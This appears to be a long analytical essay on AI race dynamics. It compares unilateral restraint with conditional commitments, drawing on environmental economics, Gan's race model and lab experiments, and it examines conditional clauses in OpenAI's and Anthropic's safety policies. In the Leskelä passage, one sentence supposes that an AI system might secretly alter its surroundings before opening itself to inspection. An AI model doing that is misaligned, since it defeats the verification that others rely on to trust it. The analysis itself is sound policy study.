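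Economists have studied one-sided restraint closely in environmental policy. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens when one country cuts its emissions further than its own interest requires. Each of the other countries cuts until removing another tonne would cost it more than the harm avoided at home. When the first country cuts more, less pollution remains, so a further tonne does less harm and the others cut less. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, shows that the slope *m* lies between −1 and 0 in such a model. Total emissions therefore fall, but by less than the first country's own cut.

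*Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann, 2004) gives a worked example with five countries. At first, country 1 cuts emissions by 30 units and the other four cut 47 each, for a total of 218. If country 1 raises its cut to 40, the others each lower theirs to 46. The total rises by only six units, to 224, which is still far below the 397 that would be best for the five countries together.

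Hoel finds a worse outcome if negotiations follow. An early cut weakens the leader's bargaining position, and total emissions after the talks can be higher than if the leader had waited. Endres and Finus, in *Playing a better global warming game*, also find that "good intentions" can lower the targets countries later agree on. A developer that hopes to bargain for a common rule, one limit that binds every developer at once, has a similar reason to save some concessions for the negotiations.

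These results depend on what the model includes. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, allow countries to trade. They split a country's response to emissions cuts elsewhere into free riding, a shift of polluting industry between countries, and a change in income. When all three operate, cuts by one group of countries can lead another group to reduce its own emissions out of self-interest.

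Caution in AI need not follow the pattern of emissions either. A disaster caused by A would destroy whatever B had protected, so A's caution gives B more reason to spend money on its own. This makes their caution complementary, provided B must spend the money whether or not disaster strikes. But B's main sacrifice may be a smaller chance of leading the market, and a market lead is worthless after a catastrophe. A's caution then raises the value of what B would give up by as much as it raises the benefit of B's caution, so B has no reason to change course unless A's caution also affects the competition for the lead.

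### A race with a shared danger and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race of this kind. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* developers picks a fixed share of its computing power for research into more capable models. Safety research gets 5 per cent and customers get the rest. Computing power doubles every six months whatever a developer decides, so a developer that halves its research share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.

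In this model, the danger at each moment depends on how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. Safety knowledge reduces both sources of danger and builds up over time. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Delay therefore gives developers time to learn more about safety, but it also means living longer with systems that are already dangerous. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would make a catastrophe more likely.

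A developer's payoff is

*S* × *D* × (*B* + *Π* × *p*).

*S* is the chance that no developer causes a catastrophe, and *D* is a discount for arriving late, at a monthly rate *r*. *B* (here a sum of money, not a developer) is what the company will be worth even if it doesn't win commercial leadership. *Π* is the extra prize for winning it, and *p* is the chance of doing so. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by *e*^*κ*, so *κ* measures how much the market rewards arriving first.

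Suppose that all *N* developers are level and one of them considers arriving a month later. Let *V* be the amount by which cumulative danger falls when every developer takes an extra month. A single developer causes only one *N*th of the danger, so its own delay is worth *V*/*N* to it. The delay costs *r* through discounting. It also lowers the chance of winning by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². As a proportion of what the developer expects to be worth, *B* + *Π*/*N*, this is a loss of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Setting the gain against the two losses and multiplying by *N* gives the racing hurdle. A developer accepts the extra month only if

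*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

A common rule delays every developer at once, so nobody's odds of winning change and the whole of *V* counts. The extra month is therefore worthwhile as long as *V* is at least *r*.

Gan assumes three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, a *κ* of 7.5 per cent and a *π* of one half. The racing hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Nearly all of the racing hurdle comes from the contest for the prize.

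| | Computing power spent on capability research (%) | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
| Two developers race | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| Four developers race | 95 | 15 | 81 |

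The best common rule cuts capability research to almost nothing and extends the period to nearly six years. A voluntary pledge to do the same would not last. At that pace, a month of delay is worth far less than 8.25 per cent, so each developer would gain by speeding up again.

Gan presents the figures as an illustrative scenario, not as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose *κ* so that racing developers would put half their computing power into research, so the model assumes the speed of the race rather than predicting it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a fall of 21 points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, no value of *κ* can produce the assumed race. The model also ignores revenue from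 customers, does not let developers change speed along the way, and assumes that the danger ends when the period does.

### What one developer's restraint achieves in that race

Gan then holds one developer to a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| A's research share (%) | Each rival's response (%) | Chance of catastrophe (%) | Chance if a common rule set the same share (%) | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved (%) |
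|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no restraint) | 50 | 75 | 75 | – |
| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 | 30 |
| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 | 27 |

Even when A almost stops, its rivals slow down only partly. Most of the fall in the chance of catastrophe, from 75 to 57 per cent, comes from A's own restraint. If the others had stayed at 50 per cent, Gan's formulas would put the chance at about 61 per cent, so their slowing down accounts for roughly 4 of the 18 points.

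After making this promise, A arrives about four years later than its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one third to about 1 per cent. The world is more likely to survive, which benefits A too, but by the same formulas A's payoff is still about a fifth lower than in the race. So a developer that cared only about its own payoff would not make the promise.

The rivals respond at all only because A's restraint changes their chances of winning. By arriving a month earlier, a rival increases its expected value by *κ* times

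*Π* × *p* × (1 − *p*) / (*B* + *Π* × *p*).

When A slows down, *p* rises for each rival. If *p* is below one half, the top of the fraction grows, because a developer closer to the lead can improve its chances more by hurrying. The bottom grows too, because the prize adds proportionally less for a developer that already expects to do well. Starting from an even race, the second effect is stronger, and rivals slow down, if

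*Π*/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2).

The threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four. A developer with a single rival can therefore count on that rival to slow down somewhat, however small the prize. With four developers, the prize has to be worth more than eight times *B* for the rivals to slow down. Otherwise, A's restraint gives the other three a real chance of winning, and they speed up.

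Gan's example has a prize of exactly three times *B*, so a small step by A does not change what its two rivals do. But if A nearly withdraws, each rival's chance of winning rises from one third to about one half, and the fraction above falls from 0.33 to 0.30. This lowers their hurdle from 8.25 to about 7.5 per cent a month, which is enough to bring their research share down to 35 per cent.

In the model behind these results, the developers have the same computing power and prospects, and A is level with its rivals when it gives up its position. Rivals could respond differently to restraint by a developer that was well ahead or far behind.

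### Promises that leave speed free

A developer may promise more safety work without promising anything about the pace of its research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 takes this form, covering audits and controls but not speed. Gan's model suggests that faster racing would cancel part of the benefit.

Suppose safety research becomes a quarter more productive for everyone. If the developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But when development is safer, a month of delay removes less danger, so the developers speed up, raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 per cent. Across the cases in which safety research becomes more productive, this speeding up cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

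Similarly, if every developer has to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety instead of 5, the developers spend all the rest on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 54 per cent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would reduce that chance to 4 per cent.

A promise about safety work is therefore worth making even if it does not limit speed. Developers will speed up in response, which offsets some of the gain from better safety research, but at least two thirds of it remains. Gan's figures apply to changes that affect all developers at once, however. If A alone takes on extra safety work, it has the same reason to hurry, while its rivals have no new safety work to offset their speed.

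In Gan's model, publishing research slows developers down only if all of them do it. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would make all the others' models arrive sooner and add to a danger they all share. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being told to. A developer that published alone would help its rivals' private work and get nothing in return. Gan also points out that real releases come late, companies keep some research secret, and foreign rivals can read what is published.

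### Restraint as a signal of danger

The argument so far assumes that B knows how dangerous the race is. If A knows more than B, perhaps because it has tested a more advanced model, its restraint can also give B information about the danger. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) studies a leader whom others are free to ignore and who has an incentive to mislead them. She can persuade them by leading by example, which means making an effort that would not be worthwhile for her if her claim were false.

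In the RAND example, racing alone brings an advantage of 2. Suppose that the cost of catastrophe is either 1 or 3, that only A knows which, and that B thinks 1 is more likely. B would then race even against a careful rival. A wants B to believe that the cost is 3 whether or not it is, because A gains from B's caution either way. B therefore has no reason to trust a warning from A.

A promise to be Careful is no more convincing by itself, since A would make it whether the danger was high or low if B would follow. But suppose A also gives up something worth 2, for example by cancelling a profitable product. If this persuades B to hold back, A gets 6 − 2 = 4. That is more than the 3 A would get from a mutual race when the loss from catastrophe is 3, but less than the 5 it would get when the loss is 1. A therefore gains from the sacrifice only when the danger is high. B can infer from the sacrifice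 that the danger is high, and then does better by being Careful (6) than by racing (5). Any sacrifice between 1 and 3 would have the same effect.

B thought it was in a prisoner's dilemma, and the promise succeeds here by revealing that the game is an assurance game. B never has to promise anything, so a promise can work this way even when only one developer can bind itself.

However, B must be able to tell how much A sacrificed. A delay that A presents as caution might be due to a shortage of chips or a disappointing model. The danger A has found must also be present in B's systems, but B may believe its own methods are safer.

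Brandt finds the same condition for pollution. A country that has privately learned that cuts are cheap can make a large cut to show other countries that theirs would be cheap too. The more closely costs are related across countries, the more likely the country is to gain from this. If costs are unrelated, a country instead wants others to believe that its own cuts are expensive, so that they do more. Brandt also warns that the country with the highest hopes of a response will go first, and that those hopes are likely to be too high.

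In *Leadership and Economic Theory*, Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002) object that Hermalin's model does not allow for inspiration. People may copy an example because they admire it, without working out what it reveals. This seems more plausible for engineers choosing an employer than for a board deciding whether to delay an AI model.

### Does restraint hand the lead to the less careful?

The usual objection to unconditional restraint is that somebody will lead anyway, so it should be a careful developer. Gan's model can't be used to test this, because all its developers do equal safety work. Suppose that the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent if developer A leads and 30 per cent if developer B leads, and that A's restraint lowers its chance of leading from one half to one quarter. The overall chance of a disaster then rises from 20 to 25 per cent. A's restraint is worthwhile for the world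 only if it also reduces the danger by more than 5 percentage points in other ways, for instance by making A's own models safer or slowing B down.

If the two developers are equally careful, the change of leader adds no danger, so the objection is only as strong as A's claim to be more careful than B. People who run AI companies may each sincerely believe that their own company is more careful than all its rivals, but at most one of them can be right.

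Amodei replies that a careful developer can change how its rivals behave, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices also attract talented staff, and competitors then copy those practices to avoid losing recruits. He says he asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar influence.

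The race to the top changes B's payoffs. Suppose that, once A has set an example, B gains an extra *t* in recruits and customers by being Careful too. In the prisoner's dilemma B gives up 1 by not racing, so it follows A only if *t* is greater than 1. This seems likely for practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing test results. It is much less likely for a long delay to a new model. A company that delayed could lose its place in the market, and might also lose recruits who want to work on the most capable systems.

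Amodei acknowledges that a leading developer has more power to raise other developers' standards, but that it also accelerates the field by staying ahead. A binding promise to slow down would worsen this conflict, because A might give up the lead that makes its example influential. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His evidence for the race to the top is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he has an interest in the conclusion. He also wants legislation to limit the speed of development, which suggests he does not expect example alone to be enough.

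### How people respond to a rival's caution

Sturm and Weimann tested whether people behave as Hoel's model assumes, using 120 economics students who played ten rounds in groups of five. In half the groups, one player chose a level of emission cuts first and the other four responded. The leaders mostly began with cuts close to the best level for the whole group. A few followers cooperated, but most took advantage of them and the leader.

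Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, set up a race between pairs of people playing rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it. A winner could lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and the main analysis covers 338 of them.

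Both preregistered predictions failed. Participants played Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk they faced was 60 or 90 per cent. Their general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. Fernández Domingos and Han later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

The rival's last move mattered more. In the main analysis, a participant who had just played Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. This fits the idea that caution is a complement, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a second model, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were about a third higher, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Some of the apparent response may come from pairs settling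 into shared habits.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, a participant's odds of playing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the participant's first move. Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is in the opposite direction, and those further ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns do not establish cause and effect.

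The experiment also differs from a real AI race because a setback hurt only the player who won, so neither player had to fear a disaster caused by the other. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, and 44 per cent of them were South African. A company board with investors and a long-term plan might respond quite differently.

Language models are not an easy substitute for human participants. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven AI models play the same game. Models that played Unsafe about equally often could still respond very differently to their opponents and to their position in the race. Some recalled the rules well but made mistakes tracking the state of the race or calculating payoffs, so their choices may not reflect any understanding of the game.

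Participants in the human experiment saw what their rival had done but could not make binding promises. A player who knew that the rival would always play Safe could easily exploit it. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always play Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step, faces a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and can expect to earn about 99 units. In the experiment, a player who tried this risked provoking the rival to play Unsafe in the next round, but a rival bound unconditionally to Safe could not have retaliated.

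## When one developer binds itself on condition that others follow

A developer keeps the power to retaliate if it makes a conditional commitment, a promise whose content depends on what its rivals do. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, A binds itself to match B's choice, Careful or Fast, and sees that choice before acting. B can no longer get 4 by choosing Fast while A is Careful. It gets 3 if it chooses Careful and 1 if it chooses Fast, because A will do the same. B therefore chooses Careful, although nobody could have relied on a promise from B to do so.

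A also gets 3. It would have got 1 without any promise, and 0 if it had promised to be Careful whatever B did. So even a developer that cares only about its own payoff has a reason to make this promise, though it had no reason to promise restraint unconditionally.

A still needs the promise even though it acts last. Without it, A would race no matter what it saw B do, and B would expect this and race too.

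### What the promise requires

B has to know about A's promise and believe it before choosing. A has to see accurately what B has done while there is still time to respond. A then has to hold back if B does and race if B races, as promised. How much binding power this takes depends on the game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A still needs a penalty greater than 1 to stop it from racing after B has held back, but it would carry out its threat without one. In the assurance game, A needs no penalty. It only has to let B choose first, and B will be Careful because that gives B a payoff of 4 instead of 1.

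A's commitment is much harder to make credible in Chicken. B would be Careful if it believed A's threat, since it would get 3 instead of 0, but A would rather back down than carry the threat out. To make the threat credible, A would have to arrange to be punished for failing to race, and it is hard to imagine a court or regulator enforcing a duty to take fewer precautions.

B may doubt A's threat in the prisoner's dilemma too. The payoffs leave out harm to outsiders. If A cares about that harm, it may stay Careful even after B has raced, because a second racer would add to the danger. B would then expect to get 4 from racing, so it would race. A reputation for conscience therefore makes A's threat harder to believe, even though it helps B trust A's promise.

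B's choice must also be hard to reverse. If B holds back until A has cancelled a training run and then starts its own, A is no better off than if it had promised unconditionally to be Careful. A can protect itself by responding to B's conduct over time, as long as it can keep observing B's work.

A also doesn't have to offer an equal exchange. It could promise that, if B is Careful, it will toss a coin and be Careful only on heads. B would still prefer to be Careful, since it could then expect 1.5 instead of the 1 it would get by racing. A could expect 3.5 instead of the 3 it would get from an equal exchange. The only developer that can bind itself can use this power to take most of the gain from cooperation, in this case by racing half the time.

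### Three developers

Suppose there are three developers, and only A can bind itself. Taking precautions adds 1 to each developer's payoff, including that of the developer taking them, but also reduces that developer's payoff by 1.5. Without promises, a developer that takes precautions loses a net 0.5, so all three race and get 0. If all three took precautions, each would get 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

A could promise to be Careful only if both others are, or if at least one other is. The cells below give the payoffs of A, B and C:

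| | A always races | A is Careful only if both others are | A is Careful if at least one other is |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C both Careful | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| B Careful, C Fast | 1, −0.5, 1 | 1, −0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 |
| B and C both Fast | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If A insists that both B and C be Careful, universal caution becomes an equilibrium. If B or C defects, it gets 1 instead of 1.5, because it saves 1.5 on precautions but loses the benefit of its own caution and of A's. A universal race is still an equilibrium too, since a developer that is Careful alone gets −0.5 instead of 0. A's promise has turned the prisoner's dilemma between B and C into an assurance game, in which each should be Careful if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be.

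If A commits to being Careful as long as at least one other developer is, a universal race is no longer an equilibrium. B would rather be Careful, which makes A Careful too and gives B a payoff of 0.5, than race and get 0. But universal caution is no longer an equilibrium either, because C can race while A and B are Careful and get 2 instead of 1.5. B and C are now in a game of chicken, in which each wants the other to be the one that joins A.

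A could also respond in proportion, by taking half of its full precautions for each rival that is Careful. A careful rival would then gain 1 from its own caution and 0.5 from A's, which equals the cost of 1.5. If precautions cost slightly less, say 1.4, each rival would be Careful whatever the other did, so universal caution would be the only equilibrium. With more rivals, A would have to divide its response into smaller parts, so precautions would have to cost even less for this to work.

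The order of moves can help too. Suppose that A will be Careful only if both B and C are, and that C sees B's choice before making its own. If B is Careful, C gets 1.5 by following and 1 by racing, so it follows. B can foresee this, so it chooses to be Careful and gets 1.5 instead of the 0 it would get by racing. The outcome in which all three race disappears because B no longer has to guess what C will do.

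Binding a second developer makes a larger difference. If A and B both bind themselves to be Careful exactly when C is, C gets 1.5 by being Careful and 0 by racing. C cannot free-ride on anyone and does not have to worry about what another unbound developer might do.

A's conditional commitment also works only if A's caution benefits the others enough. If A is a minor developer whose precautions add only 0.4 to each rival's payoff, a rival loses 1.4 by defecting but saves 1.5, so it races. A company far behind the frontier therefore can't restrain the leaders by threatening to race.

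### Promises that depend on other promises

If B can also bind itself, each developer can make its promise depend on the other's, but the two promises together may not determine what the developers do. If each promises to be Careful exactly when the other is, the promises are kept if both are Careful, but also if both race. If A promises to do whatever B does and B promises to do the opposite of A, no pair of actions keeps both promises.

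In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz avoided this circle by letting players respond to each other's instructions instead of each other's actions. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing a move, so neither player has to move first or observe what the other eventually does. If both developers submit a program that plays Careful against an identical program and Fast against any other, both play Careful and get 3. If one developer switches to a different program, its rival plays Fast and it gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

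The example is fragile, because two programs that do the same thing but are written differently would race against each other. Later programs avoid this by testing how the other program behaves. One such program, proposed by Caspar Oesterheld, cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The fixed probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

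*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, generalises the idea beyond computer programs. Each of two players chooses a commitment device whose action depends on the device the other player chose. Players remain free not to commit. The theorem shows that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure by itself.

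In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 1 by racing. Mutual caution is therefore a possible outcome, but so are a mutual race and many unequal arrangements. For instance, A could always be Careful while B races half the time, which gives A 1.5 and B 3.5, more than either gets in a mutual race. The theorem shows that being able to make conditional promises is enough to make cooperation possible, but the developers still have to agree on which cooperative outcome they want.

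For companies, the closest equivalent is a contract that takes effect only once every party has signed it. This protects each signatory from being the only one to hold back. But every party must be able to bind itself, and an unbound developer by definition cannot. Antitrust law is also an obstacle to contracts in which companies agree to slow down.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä asks whether future AI systems could use such methods among themselves. Work on program equilibrium assumes that each side knows the full text of the other's program, but current AI systems are opaque. Even a system that made itself easy to read might have secretly changed something in its surroundings first. Similarly, a developer could move the relevant work elsewhere before opening its records to inspectors.

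Leskelä also considers an arbitrator that verifies commitments but does not punish parties for breaking them, which the parties might find easier to accept than one that could punish them. Conditional promises suit this arrangement because if B breaks its word, A's return to racing is the punishment, and the arbitrator only has to report what B did.

### Small steps and repeated dealings

Developers with little power to bind themselves can still cooperate by taking small steps in turn. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes two people who would each give a large sum to the Red Cross if the other did. If one pays first, the other may then refuse. If they instead split their gifts into many small contributions and take turns, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a small sum.

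In the prisoner's dilemma above, taking full precautions lowers a developer's payoff by 1 and raises its rival's by 3. Suppose A and B divide their precautions into ten equal steps. In each round B takes a step first, which lowers its own payoff by 0.1 and raises A's by 0.3, and A then matches it. If A fails to match a step, B stops, so B never risks more than 0.1 at a time.

A would save 0.1 by refusing to match a step, but it would lose a net gain of 0.2 in every later round. So A has a reason to continue until the last round, when no later gains remain. A penalty slightly above 0.1 is enough to make A match the last step. If the developers exchanged all their precautions at once, the penalty would have to be greater than 1. Splitting the exchange into ten steps therefore reduces the binding power that A needs by nine tenths.

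Dividing the commitment into steps doesn't remove the need for a penalty. Without one, A would refuse to match the tenth and last step, so B wouldn't take it. A would then have nothing to gain from matching the ninth, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier step. Cooperation can survive without a penalty if nobody knows which round will be the last, as in the repeated RAND model. Suppose the developers play the full prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and a breach by either ends cooperation for good. A developer that breaches gains 1 at once and loses 2 in each later round. Cooperation can therefore hold if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round.

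A decisive final prize weakens both methods. If a breach brings an advantage worth 10 instead of 1, the chance of another round has to be at least five in six for the threat of future racing to deter it. If the prize also leaves the rival unable to catch up, that threat no longer works. Developers also can't divide the precautions into small steps if a single training run might settle the contest. Small steps should therefore work best early in a race, before any single step could decide it, and on matters such as sharing test results, where cheating once doesn't win the whole prize.

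### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Frontier developers have published several promises that refer to their competitors. OpenAI put one in its 2018 Charter and added another in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Three more appear in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* includes a further statement.

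| | Condition | What the developer would then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does | Stop competing with the project and assist it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly adjust its own requirements |
| Anthropic's policy: in the lead | Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon | Delay as needed to contain the risk, while it has a significant lead |
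| Anthropic's policy: strong competitors | All competitors with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic's policy: better safeguards | One competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
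| Anthropic's June 2026 statement | Other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slow down | Expect to slow down or pause as well |

The promises "careful unless you race" and "careful if you are careful" can describe exactly the same behaviour, so the wording alone doesn't settle whether a clause rewards a rival's caution or merely releases the developer from its promise. A clause rewards caution if the developer must do something valuable for a rival that holds back, and would not do it otherwise. If the clause only lowers the developer's own obligations when somebody else is careless, a careful rival gains nothing from it.

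### OpenAI's two clauses

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival offers a large reward for caution, because a project that qualified would lose a major competitor and gain its help. According to the Charter, a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But the project must also be ahead of OpenAI, so the clause rewards speed as well as caution and offers nothing to a careful developer that is behind OpenAI.

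OpenAI would also have to conclude, against its own interest, that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". An agreement in which one leading company stops competing with another is clearly open to an antitrust challenge.

OpenAI cited the Charter clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported that a new statement of OpenAI's principles in April 2026 left the clause out. Sam Altman had written that month that the answer to the corrupting pull of AGI was to share the technology broadly so that nobody held a "ring of power", which fits poorly with helping one project finish first. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by the clause.

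The clause in the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In June 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

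These conditions limit the harm that OpenAI could do by relaxing its precautions, but they also make the clause a poor deterrent. In the prisoner's dilemma above, B gains 1 by racing and loses up to 3 if A responds, so A would have to drop more than a third of its precautions before B regretted racing. A response small enough to leave the overall risk almost unchanged would probably do a careless rival very little harm. The word "may" weakens the threat further because it leaves OpenAI free not to respond.

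The clause is also too broad. It applies when any frontier developer is careless, so one company's carelessness could release OpenAI from its requirements towards everyone. C might be Careful throughout and still face a less careful OpenAI because B was careless.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 required the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, in a passage that PC Gamer quotes. It did not make the pause conditional on rivals doing the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the commitment to pause through every version up to 2.2, in May 2025. The commitment was not quite unconditional, because Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might loosen key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

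Anthropic explained the change in version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated the measures it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

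The game theory partly supports this change, since a conditional promise can influence rivals that an unconditional pause would not. But the promise works only if rivals believe it, and the policy that introduced it also gave them a reason to distrust Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination between AI companies harder. He welcomes its openness about the change, but thinks it should face consequences even if its reasons were good.

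Anthropic's clause on strong competitors comes closest to the conditional promise in the three-developer example. Anthropic would be Careful if all its relevant rivals were, and it accepts that this may mean delay. As in the example, one careless competitor is enough to release it from the obligation, and B and C may each race because each doubts that the other will be Careful.

The commitment lacks a threat, because Anthropic promises nothing about what it will do if its rivals are careless, and it may be careful anyway. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) stated that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the three clauses do not cover. This reassures the public, but a rival that expects Anthropic to hold back in any case has less reason to hold back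 itself.

The clause on being in the lead depends on competitors' capabilities, not their caution. It limits how much Anthropic can lose through restraint, because the duty to delay ends when the lead does. A rival gains nothing from the clause by being cautious, and can end the delay by catching up. The clause is valuable because a leader would use its spare time for safety work, which would matter even if nobody else responded.

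The clause on better safeguards requires much less of everyone. One rival can trigger it without waiting for the others, much as one careful rival was enough for A to follow in the three-developer example. A company that develops a good safeguard can expect Anthropic to try to adopt it, and so loses less ground by going first. But Anthropic limits the promise to safeguards that would be no more burdensome for it than for the rival, and does not promise to delay a model for them. The clause therefore suits improvements that impose little burden, which are also the easiest to obtain without any promise.

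Version 3.0 also contains a release procedure similar to OpenAI's. If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it may still go ahead, partly on the ground that competitors create much of the danger anyway. It must then publish a comparison with those competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. The Trust otherwise has little say over individual decisions, but here it could stop Anthropic from relying on the argument.

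### When Anthropic's clauses apply

Both of Anthropic's promises to delay concern "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, a model qualified if Anthropic determined that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The company reworded the threshold in version 3.1 and again in version 3.4.

Under the July wording, Anthropic's models reach the threshold if they can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also reach it if AI progress, plausibly because of automation, becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic added that a constant or slowing overall rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It reasoned that a steady trend gives less cause to expect runaway acceleration.

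That may be a sensible definition of the danger, but it shows another way to weaken a conditional promise. The three clauses kept the same wording from February to July, but Anthropic could still change when two of them applied by redefining a term elsewhere in the document.

The threshold now matters in practice. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the policy uses a broader measure of capability and an earlier baseline. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, also points out that the estimate covers well-specified tasks and ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report on where the company stood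 against its policy.

Two weeks later, Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report. The summary does not specify which part. Even if that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic would have to delay only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or strong evidence that all its close competitors were safe. It would therefore not have to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor.

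### Slowing down if others do

Anthropic's June statement comes closest to a promise about speed. It says that if developers had systems to verify each other's conduct, and others at or near the frontier also slowed down or paused, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". The statement says this would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also have to verify that the others had stopped, which is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

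The wording describes an expectation, so Anthropic would not break a promise by carrying on. A developer that intended to keep racing could say the same thing without giving anything up, and the same is true of the wishes that executives expressed at Davos.

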